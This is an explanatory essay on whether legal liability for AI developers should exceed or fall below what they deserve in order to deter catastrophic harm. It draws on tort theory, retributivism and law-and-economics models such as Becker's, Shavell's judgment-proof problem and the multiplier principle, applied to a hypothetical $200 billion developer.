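# When should liability depart from what is deserved in order to prevent a catastrophe? The case of AI developers

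## What does proportional liability mean?

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm or a wrong. A liable person or company owes money to a victim or to the state, and a person may go to prison for a serious crime. Courts and legislatures usually base the size of this burden on the damage the defendant has already done or how badly the defendant behaved, and they call the burden proportionate when it fits. This approach works less well when an activity carries a small chance of enormous harm, as developing artificial intelligence may. If an AI system could cause a disaster too large for any company to pay for, sanctions that fit the developer's smaller wrongs might do little to prevent it. One response is to make the developer pay more than it deserves, and another, for different reasons, is to let it pay less.

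Proportional liability here means liability whose size matches what the liable party deserves. We can measure what a party deserves in at least three ways: by the harm, the wrongdoer's blame, or the risk. These measures can give very different answers about the same act, so what the party deserves is unclear until we choose one.

### Sanctions and their grounds

Most lawsuits over injuries fall under tort law, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes as a set of wrongs that entitle one person to a remedy from another. The standard remedy is compensatory damages, money that covers the victim's loss. In a judgment reprinted in Open Casebook's *Tort Damages*, the court explains that the award is meant to put the injured person, as far as possible, in the position she would have been in without the wrong, and not to punish anyone.

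Punitive damages go beyond the loss. The victim still receives them, but the court awards them to punish the defendant or to deter. A civil penalty goes to the state, usually because a company broke a statute or a regulator's rule, and requires no criminal conviction. A criminal fine also goes to the state, but it requires a conviction and carries more blame, though the sums may be identical. The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch argues similarly in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing* that a fine and a tax both take money, but only the fine expresses disapproval of the person who pays. Courts can't imprison a corporation, only the people who run it or work for it.

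A court also needs a ground for imposing any of these. Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Herstein, in *Legal Luck*, gives as examples an employer who answers for an employee's negligence on the job and a manufacturer who answers for a defect that was not its fault. Under negligence, a defendant is liable if it failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken and so injured someone to whom it owed that care. One well-known test of reasonable care, the Hand formula, compares the burden B of a precaution with the expected harm PL, which is the probability P of an accident multiplied by the loss L it would cause. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when B < PL.

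Ford once relied on this reasoning in court. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* recounts that the company estimated a feature to reduce the risk of explosions would have cost $137 million across all its cars and prevented $49.5 million in damages. The jury still found Ford negligent, so at least those jurors did not treat the formula as the only test of reasonable care.

Recklessness means going ahead despite a serious risk that one knows about, and intent means aiming at the harm or knowing that it will follow. Both describe a state of mind. Postema points out in *Search for an Explanatory Theory of Torts* that legal negligence is instead a property of conduct, so a person who tries hard and still falls below the standard is negligent in law, even where ordinary morality would excuse him.

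### Harm, blame and risk

On the harm measure, a sanction is proportionate when it matches the loss the defendant caused. On the blame measure, it must match the defendant's culpability, which depends on what he knew, what he intended, and how far he fell short of what others could fairly ask of him. On the risk measure, it must match the expected harm of the conduct when he acted, whether or not anyone was hurt.

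Theorists of punishment tend to combine harm and culpability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* names two dimensions of a wrong's gravity, the harm "inflicted or risked" and the wrongdoer's culpability, and von Hirsch's list is nearly the same. Theorists disagree about whether a wrong is graver when the risked harm actually occurs. Feinberg, and later Alexander, Ferzan and Morse, held that it is not; Levy, Westen and Walen have argued against that view. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, was drafted to make actual harm irrelevant but does not fully do so.

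Even people who agree on the dimensions find it hard to combine them. The encyclopedia takes a question from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: is it worse to destroy a city through negligence, or to wound one policeman on purpose? Destroying the city is clearly worse when measured by harm, but wounding the policeman is clearly worse when measured by blame. To rank them overall, we would need a way to weigh harm against blame, and we lack one. An AI developer whose system caused a catastrophe could easily be in the position of the person who destroys the city, having caused vast harm through perhaps nothing worse than negligence.

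A person who causes harm may have created less risk than someone who causes none. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006) illustrate this in *Accident Law for Egalitarians* with two imaginary drivers. David always drives carefully until one morning, in a rush to get to work, he speeds and causes a crash that blinds a woman called Amy. Ed speeds, cuts other cars off and runs stop signs every day, but he hits nobody, partly because the people around him slow down. David owes damages for Amy's blindness, while Ed pays nothing even though he has created far more risk over the years. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a fair system must include some liability for creating risk, though not necessarily as much as for causing harm.

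The blame someone deserves can also differ from the risk they create. A poor marksman who fires at a rival from a mile away intends murder but creates almost no risk. A laboratory may deserve no blame for creating a great deal of risk if nobody could have known about it at the time.

Over the long run, the harm and risk measures roughly agree. A driver who paid in full for every accident he caused would, over enough years, pay about the expected harm of his driving. But this requires many repetitions and the ability to pay each time, and neither condition holds for a catastrophe.

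### Waldron's two drivers

Full compensation is proportionate to the loss, but it can be far out of proportion to what the defendant deserves. Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, illustrates this with an example that Keating (2006) quotes at length in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*. Two drivers, named Fate and Fortune, are driving through a shopping district at about the speed limit, and both glance for a moment at a shoe sale. Nothing happens to Fortune, but Fate fails to see that the traffic has slowed and hits a motorcyclist, Mr. Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, which is modest for such an injury but enough to bankrupt Fate.

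The two drivers did the same thing, so on the blame measure they deserve the same liability, and very little of it. Keating cites a 1970 US Department of Transportation study of "good" drivers in Washington, D.C., defined as those with no accident in the previous five years. On average, they made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. If a glance at a shop window deserved a $5 million bill, most drivers would deserve several. So an award that exactly equals the harm can still be far more than the fault deserves.

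According to a teacher's class notes, Philosophy with Louise's *Luck in Tort Law Day 2* (2011), Waldron thinks it would be even more unfair for Hurt to bear the loss, since Hurt did nothing wrong. He prefers a public fund to which all drivers contribute. Connell's *Justice for Victims of Injury* describes a similar arrangement in New Zealand, where a no-fault scheme replaced compensatory damages for personal injury. The notes also give Waldron's reply to the idea that liability is a fair lottery, in which Fate and Fortune held identical tickets when they looked away. He replies that equal chances do not make the burdens equal, because only Fate ends up paying.

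Goldberg and Zipursky (2007), in *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, reject the charge that this is arbitrary. On their view, tort law exists to let people who have been wronged get redress, so liability has to depend on whether anyone got hurt. Hurt has a complaint against Fate and none against Fortune. That seems right as far as it goes, but it defends the $5 million without appealing to blame, and gives no reason to think that Fate's glance was bad enough to deserve a liability that large. Keating, in *Negligent Wrongs*, accepts the underlying distinction as a broad generalization: criminal law characteristically responds with punishment, and tort law with reparation.

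Another reply is that the drivers are not equally to blame. Thomas Nagel imagined a truck driver who neglects to have his brakes checked and then kills a child. He will blame himself far more than if no child had run into the road, though the neglect would have been the same. Philosophers call this moral luck, and anyone who accepts it can say that Fate deserves to pay more than Fortune, though it doesn't follow that he deserves to pay $5 million more.

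Baker (2008), in *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents*, thinks that insurance mostly removes the problem in practice. American drivers almost never pay a claim out of their own pockets, and careless drivers who cause no accident help pay, through their premiums, for the accidents of those who do. He says insurance can remove the problem completely only if the policy covers the whole liability and the premium depends on the driver's risky habits rather than his accidents. When he wrote, compulsory cover was typically only $25,000 per injured person. If Fate carried the minimum and had few assets, insurance might spare him, but Hurt would bear most of the loss.

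The story applies less well to companies than it might seem to. Fate was inattentive for a second, while a company that releases a product has usually spent months deciding what to test and what to leave out. Keating argues that most modern accidents come from organized activities rather than isolated acts, and he would use strict liability to charge the costs of accidents to the activities that cause them. An AI developer might well deserve more blame than Fate, but there would still be a gap between the blame and the loss, and it widens as the loss grows.

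### Two other meanings of proportion

Tort lawyers use "proportional liability" for a different rule, which divides a loss among parties by their share of the fault, or scales damages to the probability that the defendant caused the loss. Open Casebook's *Damages* includes a case in which a judge found Cheryl May, who died in a collision with a Greyhound bus, 90 percent at fault and Greyhound 10 percent. Under a rule of this kind, Greyhound would pay a tenth of the damages. The rule determines how much of the damages each party pays, but not whether the total is the right amount.

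It is easier to confuse proportional liability with "proportionality" in human-rights law, where judges ask whether a measure is too burdensome for the end it serves. Von Hirsch calls this prospective, a matter of means and ends, whereas proportion in sentencing is retrospective and compares the penalty with the crime already committed. Lee (2024), in *Proportionalities*, finds further meanings in the ethics of self-defense and war and warns against confusing them. A $1 billion penalty for a small lapse might not be too burdensome if it would prevent a disaster, but it may still be grossly out of proportion to the lapse. The risk measure is also retrospective, because it counts the danger that the defendant's own conduct created and not future dangers that the penalty might avert.

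Von Hirsch cares about the retrospective kind because he thinks that punishing someone means doing something unpleasant to him in a way that conveys that he did wrong. A more severe penalty expresses stronger condemnation, so when the state punishes one crime more than another, it treats that crime as worse. He imagines two offenders, A and B, whose crimes are equally serious. B gets the longer sentence because he seems more likely to reoffend. The extra time may prevent some crime, but B can object that the court has blamed him more than A for conduct that was no worse. Von Hirsch agrees that punishment should prevent crime. If it served no such purpose, he thinks, the state should express blame without making people suffer. But he thinks the threat of punishment should supplement a moral appeal, and the more severe penalties become, the more the threat displaces that appeal.

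This account gives firmer guidance on how to rank penalties than on how large they should be. Similar crimes should get similar penalties and graver crimes heavier ones, but that does not settle whether an armed robber deserves two years or three. Ranking alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a scale of fines from $1 to $100 could put every crime in the right order, including murder. Desert therefore needs some rough anchor points. A legal system has latitude over where to put them, and it may have none for a new kind of harm.

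Von Hirsch was writing about criminal punishment, and his argument applies only partly to damages. Most of it applies to punitive damages, because they are similar to fines. Compensatory damages express less blame, although Keating insists that a finding of negligence is still a criticism of what the defendant did.

### Desert, consequences and departures

Consequentialists hold that only the effects of a sanction, such as the harm it prevents, can justify it. Jeremy Bentham, whom Lee quotes, thought all punishment was in itself an evil, acceptable only so far as it promised to prevent a greater one. Retributivists hold that what a wrongdoer deserves justifies punishment, or at least limits it. Negative retributivists think nobody should be punished more than he deserves, but that there need be no duty to punish him that much. Positive retributivists think desert is itself a reason to punish,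 so too light a sanction is also unjust. Limiting retributivists think desert is too vague to determine an exact sanction, but that it sets a range within which deterrence or some other aim may decide.

Lee discusses a proposal by Marah McLeod that shows how a ceiling could work in practice. The judge would first state on the record the most punishment the offender deserves, and only then choose a penalty, at or below that maximum, that best serves all the purposes of sentencing. Von Hirsch's objection to the limiting view also applies to schemes like this, because two people who are equally to blame could receive quite different punishments.

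The deserved level is the sanction that fits the wrong, on whichever measure one adopts. An upward departure sets the sanction above that level, and a downward departure sets it below, in both cases for a preventive reason. Mercy also gives a wrongdoer less than she deserves, but out of compassion rather than for prevention. Anyone who wants to allow departures needs a trigger, the condition that must hold before a court or legislature may depart.

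What counts as a departure from desert depends on how desert is measured. Suppose a court makes a developer pay for the danger it created as well as for the loss it caused. The extra sum is an upward departure if desert is measured by harm, but part of what the developer deserves to pay if it is measured by risk.

### A developer worth $200 billion

A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. A developer worth $200 billion deploys a model. The deployment has a 1 in 5 chance of causing an incident with $20 million of damage, which the company can easily pay for. It also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with $1 trillion of damage, five times what the company is worth. Only the $20 million incident happens.

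On the harm measure, only the $20 million matters to the deserved level of liability. The catastrophe is irrelevant, just as the other people Fate might have hit but didn't are irrelevant to Fate's liability.

The figures are of little use for measuring blame, which depends on what the developer knew about each danger, which precautions it considered and why it left any of them out. A company that saw the 1 in 10,000 estimate and released the model anyway to beat a competitor is much more to blame than one that searched hard for such a danger and found nothing, even though the harm and the risk are the same in both cases.

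The risk measure adds up both dangers, each as its size multiplied by its probability. The sum includes the $1 trillion even though nobody has lost any of it.

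## Why might deserved sanctions fail to deter a catastrophe?

A consequentialist would start with how a sanction affects the $200 billion developer's behavior, rather than with what the developer deserves. She would approve of a sanction if the prospect of paying it leads the company to take the precautions worth their cost. A sanction that exactly matches the harm or the blame can fail this test. A charge equal to the risk would pass if someone collected it in advance. But courts usually wait until somebody is hurt, and the developer couldn't pay for a trillion dollars of damage.

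Deserved sanctions can fail to deter because some wrongdoers escape liability and others run out of money to pay. Economists would address the first problem by raising the sanction, but that does not solve the second, which is more serious for a catastrophe.

### Bentham, Becker and the expected sanction

Bentham thought punishment was an evil, but he saw a reason to make it larger than the harm. A thief who is caught one time in four, and then only has to give back what he took, profits from stealing. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) write that Bentham had the essential formula in 1789, and that economists then paid the subject little attention until Gary Becker's 1968 article started a large literature.

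In that article, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted in 1974), Becker does without special theories of the criminal mind and treats an offense like any other economic choice. A person commits it if he expects to do better that way than by spending his time on something else. Suppose the offense brings him Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad for him as losing f dollars. His expected utility, which is the satisfaction he gets from each outcome weighted by its probability, is

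EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. Raising either p or f makes the offense less attractive. For someone who is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average outcome, all that matters is the product pf, the expected sanction. A 25 percent chance of a $4,000 fine deters him exactly as much as a 10 percent chance of a $10,000 fine, since both come to $1,000. Economists usually treat companies as risk-neutral, so this simple version of the model is the one that matters most for an AI developer.

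Becker then asks which p and f are best for society. He adds up the damage from offenses, the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of punishing them, and looks for the combination that makes the total smallest:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offenses, D is the net damage they do, and C is the cost of police and courts. The coefficient b is the cost to society of each dollar's worth of punishment. It is about zero for a fine, because the state gains what the offender loses, and more than one for prison, because taxpayers pay for the guards.

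Becker's model minimizes a social loss, L, which has no term for desert. Catching offenders costs more than fining them, so if offenders are risk-neutral, the state should catch very few and fine those few very heavily. Becker considered the rival idea that the punishment should fit the crime. He says the state could do this by convicting nearly all offenders and setting the punishment, f, equal to the harm, but that this would ignore the cost.

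### Harm divided by the chance of liability

A wrongdoer who pays only some of the time should pay more when he does. Polinsky and Shavell set the fine at h/p, the harm divided by the probability of detection, so a $1,000 harm with a 25 percent chance of detection calls for a $4,000 fine. The wrongdoer then pays h on average (p × h/p = h), so he goes ahead only if the act is worth more to him than the harm it does. *Deterrence and Damages* calls this the multiplier principle and reports that some economically minded judges have begun to recognize it as a possible reason for punitive damages.

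Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply the rule to civil awards. In the same example, the injurer would pay $1,000 in compensatory damages and $3,000 in punitive damages. They argue that courts should ordinarily add punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Another reason to add them is to take away the illicit satisfaction that some people get from malicious acts. Otherwise, in their view, it hardly matters how badly the defendant behaved or how rich it is, although American law gives weight to both.

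Calandrillo (2012) accepts two consequences of this view. The first is that a defendant who has previously escaped liability, even by luck, should pay punitive damages whether or not their conduct was outrageous. The second is that an enormous award against a defendant whose conduct was merely offensive can deter too much. Courts may already have moved partway toward the first position, since *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* notes that many awards now arise from essentially accidental, though reckless, conduct.

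On the harm measure, the extra $3,000 is an upward departure. A company that did the same thing hundreds of times would pay about as much in total as the harm it caused, so the departure disappears over the long run. But someone who did it once and happened to get caught also pays for harm caused by others who were not caught.

An AI company can escape liability in many ways. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that providers of AI legal services often limit their liability by contract, and that proving a claim against them often costs too much to be worthwhile. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that developers may also escape liability for harms that reach the victim through a long chain of causes. If people use AI systems to interfere with an election, a lawsuit against the developer is unlikely. If a leading laboratory publishes details that help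 its rivals catch up, and the whole industry speeds up as a result, no court will hold that laboratory liable for the accidents that follow. The multiplier can't help in these cases, because h/p grows without limit as p approaches zero, and when p is zero there is no judgment to multiply.

The p in this formula is the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay once the harm has happened, not the chance of the accident. A court should not multiply damages by 10,000 because a catastrophe had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. If it happened, the developer would owe the full trillion dollars, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying that much is already the right incentive. So the rule adds nothing to ordinary damages if everyone could trace the catastrophe to its source and the developer can pay.

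### Wrongdoers who cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when a party is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full what it legally owes. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss of ℓ. Society wants him to minimize

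x + p(x)ℓ

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are smaller than ℓ will minimize

x + p(x)y

under strict liability. He keeps spending on care until another dollar would save him less than a dollar of his own money, and ignores whatever else it would save the victims. If his assets are small enough, he takes no care at all.

Someone who can't pay for all the harm he might cause may also take up activities he should have left alone. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company would bear at most $100 million of that, so the plant may look like a good investment when it isn't. If the company builds the plant, it may also spend too little on safety.

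Shavell shows why such companies won't buy insurance voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses his victims would otherwise have borne. A risk-neutral injurer in his position never buys cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only if his assets are above a certain level.

Even when a plant's owner buys liability insurance, its effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can check whether the plant has installed a safety device, it can charge less for having one, which gives the owner a reason to install it. But an insurer that can't tell how well the plant trains its operators has to charge the same premium regardless, so the owner has even less reason to train them than without insurance. Shavell (2005) studied laws that would require a minimum level of assets or insurance before anyone may take up a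 risky activity.

The prospect of bankruptcy can also encourage a company to spend on safety, because the money would otherwise go to its victims if an accident bankrupted it. The victims in effect pay for part of the safety, as the economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990, so a poor company might even take too much care. But Shavell later observed that the effect is smaller when an accident is less likely. For a 1 in 10,000 danger, the company's discount on $50 million of safety spending would be about $5,000.

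### The $50 million precaution

A 1 in 10,000 chance that the $200 billion developer causes a $1 trillion catastrophe amounts to $100 million of expected harm. Suppose the company could eliminate this risk by spending $50 million on extra testing and security.

The developer should take the precaution, because it costs $50 million and would avoid $100 million of expected harm. Under the Hand formula, omitting it is negligent. But the developer can't lose more than it has. If the catastrophe happened and the courts took everything, it would lose $200 billion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected loss of only $20 million, so a company that cares only about money would not spend $50 million to avoid it.

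Even $20 million is a high estimate, because it assumes that the courts still work after the catastrophe, that they trace it to the right company, and that the company still exists to be sued. If no court or company would survive the disaster, the developer's expected liability is zero and it has no financial reason to prevent the disaster. The executives presumably want to stay alive, which gives them some reason to be careful, but it doesn't make them take everyone else's lives into account.

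Larger damages would not help here. Even if a court announced that it would double the damages for a catastrophe to $2 trillion, the developer's expected loss would still be $20 million.

The developer gets an even worse return on a precaution that makes the catastrophe smaller but no less likely. Halving the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion would reduce society's expected harm by $50 million but save the developer nothing, because liability for either amount would take all its assets.

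The choice between strict liability and negligence also affects deterrence. Suppose the only available precaution costs $30 million and halves the chance of catastrophe, preventing $50 million of expected harm. Without it, a developer worth $400 billion faces an expected bill of $40 million. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce that bill to $20 million, and the company won't spend $30 million to save $20 million. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution would save it the full $40 million, and the company takes it. This illustrates Shavell's result that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence. Negligence doesn't eliminate the problem, though, because a developer worth $200 billion faces an expected bill of only $20 million and would skip the precaution under either rule.

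This is a reason to collect money, or to require precautions, before the catastrophe happens. Weil would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that the developer can afford to pay for, and others would use regulation or compulsory insurance. But insurance is limited too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that the most cover any company holds is in the low tens of billions of dollars, and he doubts that it exceeds $20 billion. The reserves behind all American property and casualty insurance come to about $1.1 trillion, roughly the cost of this one hypothetical catastrophe. If the law made the developer buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, a fair premium for this danger would be $2 million. The developer's expected cost would rise from $20 million to $22 million, still less than half the price of the precaution.

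### Which AI developers could pay?

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, used figures from mid-2025 to ask which real developers would be judgment-proof for a liability of $20 billion, the most that insurers could plausibly cover. He thought it extremely unlikely that such a bill would ruin Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He found it very plausible that it would ruin smaller companies like Mistral, Cohere and Imbue. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because their investors might have provided the money or might have pulled out. xAI seemed safer because it had the backing of Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, and controlled a very large supercomputer.

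Finances in this industry change so fast that these verdicts may no longer describe the same companies. Trout expected the startups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. His observation that much of a young AI company's value is in its algorithms and staff should hold for longer. In a bankruptcy, the staff can leave and the algorithms may not sell for much. The owners of a $200 billion company could therefore lose everything while the victims collected far less than $200 billion.

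Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion that insurance could correct in the AI industry. In an earlier article, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), he had put overcoming it first among his reasons for compulsory insurance. His intuition now is that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Musk would act very differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or $80 billion, in cash at all times. Shavell's model assumes that a company cares only about its current assets, and leaves out future profits, the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders.

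That is a fair criticism of the model, but it depends heavily on the $20 billion threshold, which Trout chose because he was asking what insurers could do. At a threshold of $1 trillion, almost everyone is judgment-proof, including a company with net assets of a few hundred billion dollars.

Of the other factors Weil discusses, fear of losing future profits should make a company more careful than its bank balance alone would, while a race with competitors should make it less careful. He also says that safety research is a public good, because a laboratory that makes a discovery can't easily stop its rivals from using it. Each laboratory would therefore do too little of this research even if it expected to pay for every accident it caused.

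### How severe is too severe?

Consequentialists think a sanction is too large if it prevents things that were worth doing. Suppose the law made our developer expect to pay $300 million for a danger with an expected harm of $100 million. It would then be willing to spend $250 million to remove the danger, which would waste $150 million. Or it might cancel a model whose benefits exceeded all its other costs by $200 million, even though society would have been better off with the model despite its danger.

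How serious the risk of overdeterrence is depends on the ground of liability. Polinsky and Shavell point out that under a fault rule, a very large fine shouldn't cause overdeterrence, because anyone can avoid it by taking proper care. In their example, a $700 precaution would prevent $1,000 of harm, and any fine of $4,000 or more is enough to make people take it. But if courts make mistakes, a company that takes proper care may fear that a jury will say otherwise, and spend far too much on looking careful. Such mistakes seem likely with advanced AI, because the technology is so new that nobody is very sure what proper care is.

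The multiplier is only a special case. If people dislike risk, Polinsky and Shavell expect the best fine to be lower than h/p, because a smaller fine will deter them and because the risk burdens those who are not deterred. *Reflections on Optimal Punishment* (Friedman, 1981) proposes the more general rule that the punishment should equal the net cost of changing the level of punishment just enough to produce one more crime. This cost can be more or less than the damage the crime does. For example, when enforcement is expensive, society may do better to tolerate some harmful acts than to pay to stop them.

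Very severe sanctions can also make the worst offenses more likely. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1970) is the usual source for the idea of marginal deterrence, that a wrongdoer should always have more to lose by doing something worse. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for stealing five dollars, he might as well steal five thousand. If a court would bankrupt an AI developer over the $20 million incident, the developer would have no money left to lose in the $1 trillion catastrophe, and so no financial reason to stop the incident from becoming one. It would also have a strong reason to hide the incident.

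In the simplest version of Becker's model, the only upper limit on the best sanction is the wrongdoer's wealth, but adding to the model can introduce other limits. In *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (1984), Polinsky and Shavell credit Becker with showing that the best fine for a risk-neutral person is everything he owns. They also cite the judge and scholar Richard Posner, who argued in 1980 for fining white-collar criminals rather than imprisoning them, since fines cost society less. But the same reasoning allows prison once a fine has taken everything the wrongdoer owns, as it would for a developer facing a trillion-dollar catastrophe. For a company, that would mean imprisoning its executives.

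A more practical limit, which Becker noticed, is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they find the punishment too harsh. Raising f then lowers p, so the expected sanction may not rise.

Companies can also arrange to have less to lose. The owner of a taxi fleet can put each pair of cabs in a separate company, so that the victim of a crash can sue only the company that owns the cab involved. A business can borrow heavily and pledge its assets to the lender, who then collects before the victims do. The larger the sanction, the more a company gains from doing this, so beyond some point a harsher law may just lead companies to leave less for victims to collect.

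### Do larger sanctions deter companies?

The argument so far assumes that companies respond to expected sanctions roughly as they do in the model. The evidence on this is patchy, and much of the best evidence is about individual people.

Becker cites two early studies, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, that compared the rates of seven serious crimes across American states. Both the probability of conviction and the severity of punishment seemed to reduce crime, and the probability usually had the larger effect. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a 2013 review of decades of later research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin similarly found much better evidence that people are deterred by the likelihood of getting caught than by the length of the sentence.

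In *Principles for choice of sentence*, von Hirsch describes a difficulty that these studies face. Having a penalty probably deters better than having none, but crime rates also depend on so many economic and social factors that researchers have little ability to measure how changing the penalty affects a particular crime. He wrote this in the 1980s, and methods have improved a good deal since then.

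It is also unclear how much of the finding applies to companies. In Becker's model, certainty matters more than severity only if offenders like taking risks. A burglar may well like risks, but a company might just multiply the probability of a sanction by its size, in which case severity should deter it about as well as certainty does. But a sanction on a company may not reach the people who make its decisions. Polinsky and Shavell warn that punitive damages often fall on shareholders and customers while the employees who were to blame go unpunished. An executive who expects to leave before the company is sanctioned may give little weight to the size of the sanction.

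The most direct test of punitive damages is probably W. Kip Viscusi's 1998 comparison, in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, of American states that allow them with the handful that generally do not. He examined outcomes that should be better if punitive damages deter, including accident rates, chemical spills and medical injuries, and found no significant difference. He concluded that courts should stop awarding punitive damages against companies in environmental and safety cases. Theodore Eisenberg and David Luban disputed this in the same journal.

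Viscusi's result is evidence against large claims for punitive damages, but weaker evidence than it appears. A manufacturer that sells in all fifty states faces punitive damages in most of them wherever its factory is, and it won't design a more dangerous product just for the few states without them, such as Nebraska. Those states also differ from the others in their industries and regulations. And because large awards are rare everywhere, they could have a real effect on a state's accident rate that is too small to detect.

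Research on other kinds of sanction against companies is mixed as well. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined the results of many studies in a 2016 review of corporate-crime deterrence. They found that new laws, punishments and regulators' inspections did not work consistently on their own, but that combining them reduced offending. Corporate crime is hard to measure in such studies because most of the offences researchers can count are those regulators have already caught.

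Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) is a cleaner study. The US workplace-safety regulator had begun issuing press releases about companies whose fines were above a certain cutoff. Johnson compared compliance around workplaces fined just above the cutoff with compliance around those fined just below it, which got no press release. The publicity made other workplaces comply much better, and he estimates that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. This is good evidence that companies respond to what happens to others. But they were responding to publicity, not a larger fine, and Johnson thinks they mainly feared trouble with their own workers.

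The evidence is better on companies that can't pay. Trout's literature review describes the environmental studies as strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that small companies had multiplied in hazardous industries, as one would expect if businesses were moving their hazardous work into companies with few assets. Boomhower (2019) studied oil and gas producers in Texas after the state began to require them to post bonds or other financial security. Many of the smallest producers left the business, and the industry's environmental record improved. These results are roughly what Shavell's model predicts when owners have to put up money in advance.

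### From frequent accidents to rare ones

None of this research covers a risk like a 1 in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss. A developer could release a thousand models as dangerous as the one in the example and still have about a 90 percent chance of never causing the catastrophe. In that case, its managers would see a thousand successes and might reasonably feel their critics were wrong. A researcher would also see no difference between careful developers and careless ones.

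Studies of ordinary accidents probably overstate, in one respect, how well liability would deter a catastrophe. A trucking company has crashes every year and sees its premiums rise when its drivers get careless. Trout notes that when accidents are frequent, companies are less likely to be overconfident or to put off safety research because the losses seem far away. When the risk is a rare catastrophe, a company can do both for years without losing money.

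In another respect, the studies may understate how well liability would deter AI developers. Trout reports that, in studies of product safety, increased liability sometimes has little or no effect. But buyers can stop buying a dangerous product, so the manufacturer already has a reason to make it safe, and liability adds less. The victims of an AI catastrophe might never have used the model, so they could not have protected themselves by switching to a competitor. Any financial reason the developer has to protect them would have to come mostly from the law.

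The Texas study is the closest match to the problem of the developer that can't pay, but the two cases still differ greatly. An oil producer and the state that sets the size of its bond both know roughly what it costs to plug an old well, but nobody has a figure like that for an AI catastrophe. The 1 in 10,000 chance in the example was made up, and if the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be $10 million and the $50 million precaution would not be worth buying.

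## Can a believer in desert accept a harsher sanction?

A fine far larger than the harm could make the $200 billion developer more careful. Suppose the $50 million precaution would prevent the $20 million incident as well as the catastrophe, and the law sets a $500 million fine for such an incident. The incident has a 1 in 5 chance of happening, so the expected fine is $100 million, twice the cost of the precaution. That may satisfy a consequentialist, but a retributivist will want to know what the company did to deserve a fine twenty-five times as large as the damage.

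She might accept it for any of three reasons. She could argue that the company deserves the fine because it knowingly put a vast number of people at risk. She could admit that the fine is undeserved but argue that desert can be overridden when enough is at stake. Or she could argue that preventing wrongs is a separate activity from giving people what they deserve, with its own rules. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has defended the claims about risk and prevention, and he is a leading critic of the idea that desert can be overridden past a threshold.

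### Punishment for the risk itself

How much harm an act causes depends partly on luck, and many retributivists think luck shouldn't affect what a person deserves. Alexander (1980), in *The Doomsday Machine*, notes that many people would punish a failed murderer as severely as a successful one, at least if he did everything he thought necessary to kill.

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, writing with Stephen Morse, built a theory of criminal law on this idea. They measure culpability by the risks a person believes he is imposing on others and his reasons for imposing them. A driver who speeds to get a dying passenger to a hospital may impose the same risk as one who speeds for fun, but he isn't culpable, because he has a good enough reason. Whether either driver hits anyone makes no difference to what he deserves.

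Suppose our developer saw the 1 in 10,000 estimate, understood it, and skipped the precaution to save $50 million. Suppose also that the $1 trillion loss consists entirely of deaths, valued at about $13 million each, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation has used. The catastrophe would then kill about 77,000 people, so releasing the model would kill nearly eight people on average. A company that knowingly accepted this to save $50 million seems to deserve a severe sanction, even if the release led only to a $20 million incident.

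The developer might reply that the model's value justified the risk. Car makers also know that their products will kill people, and we don't usually call them reckless for selling cars. But benefits justify only the risks needed to get them. The developer could have released the same model with the precaution, so the model's benefits don't justify leaving the precaution out.

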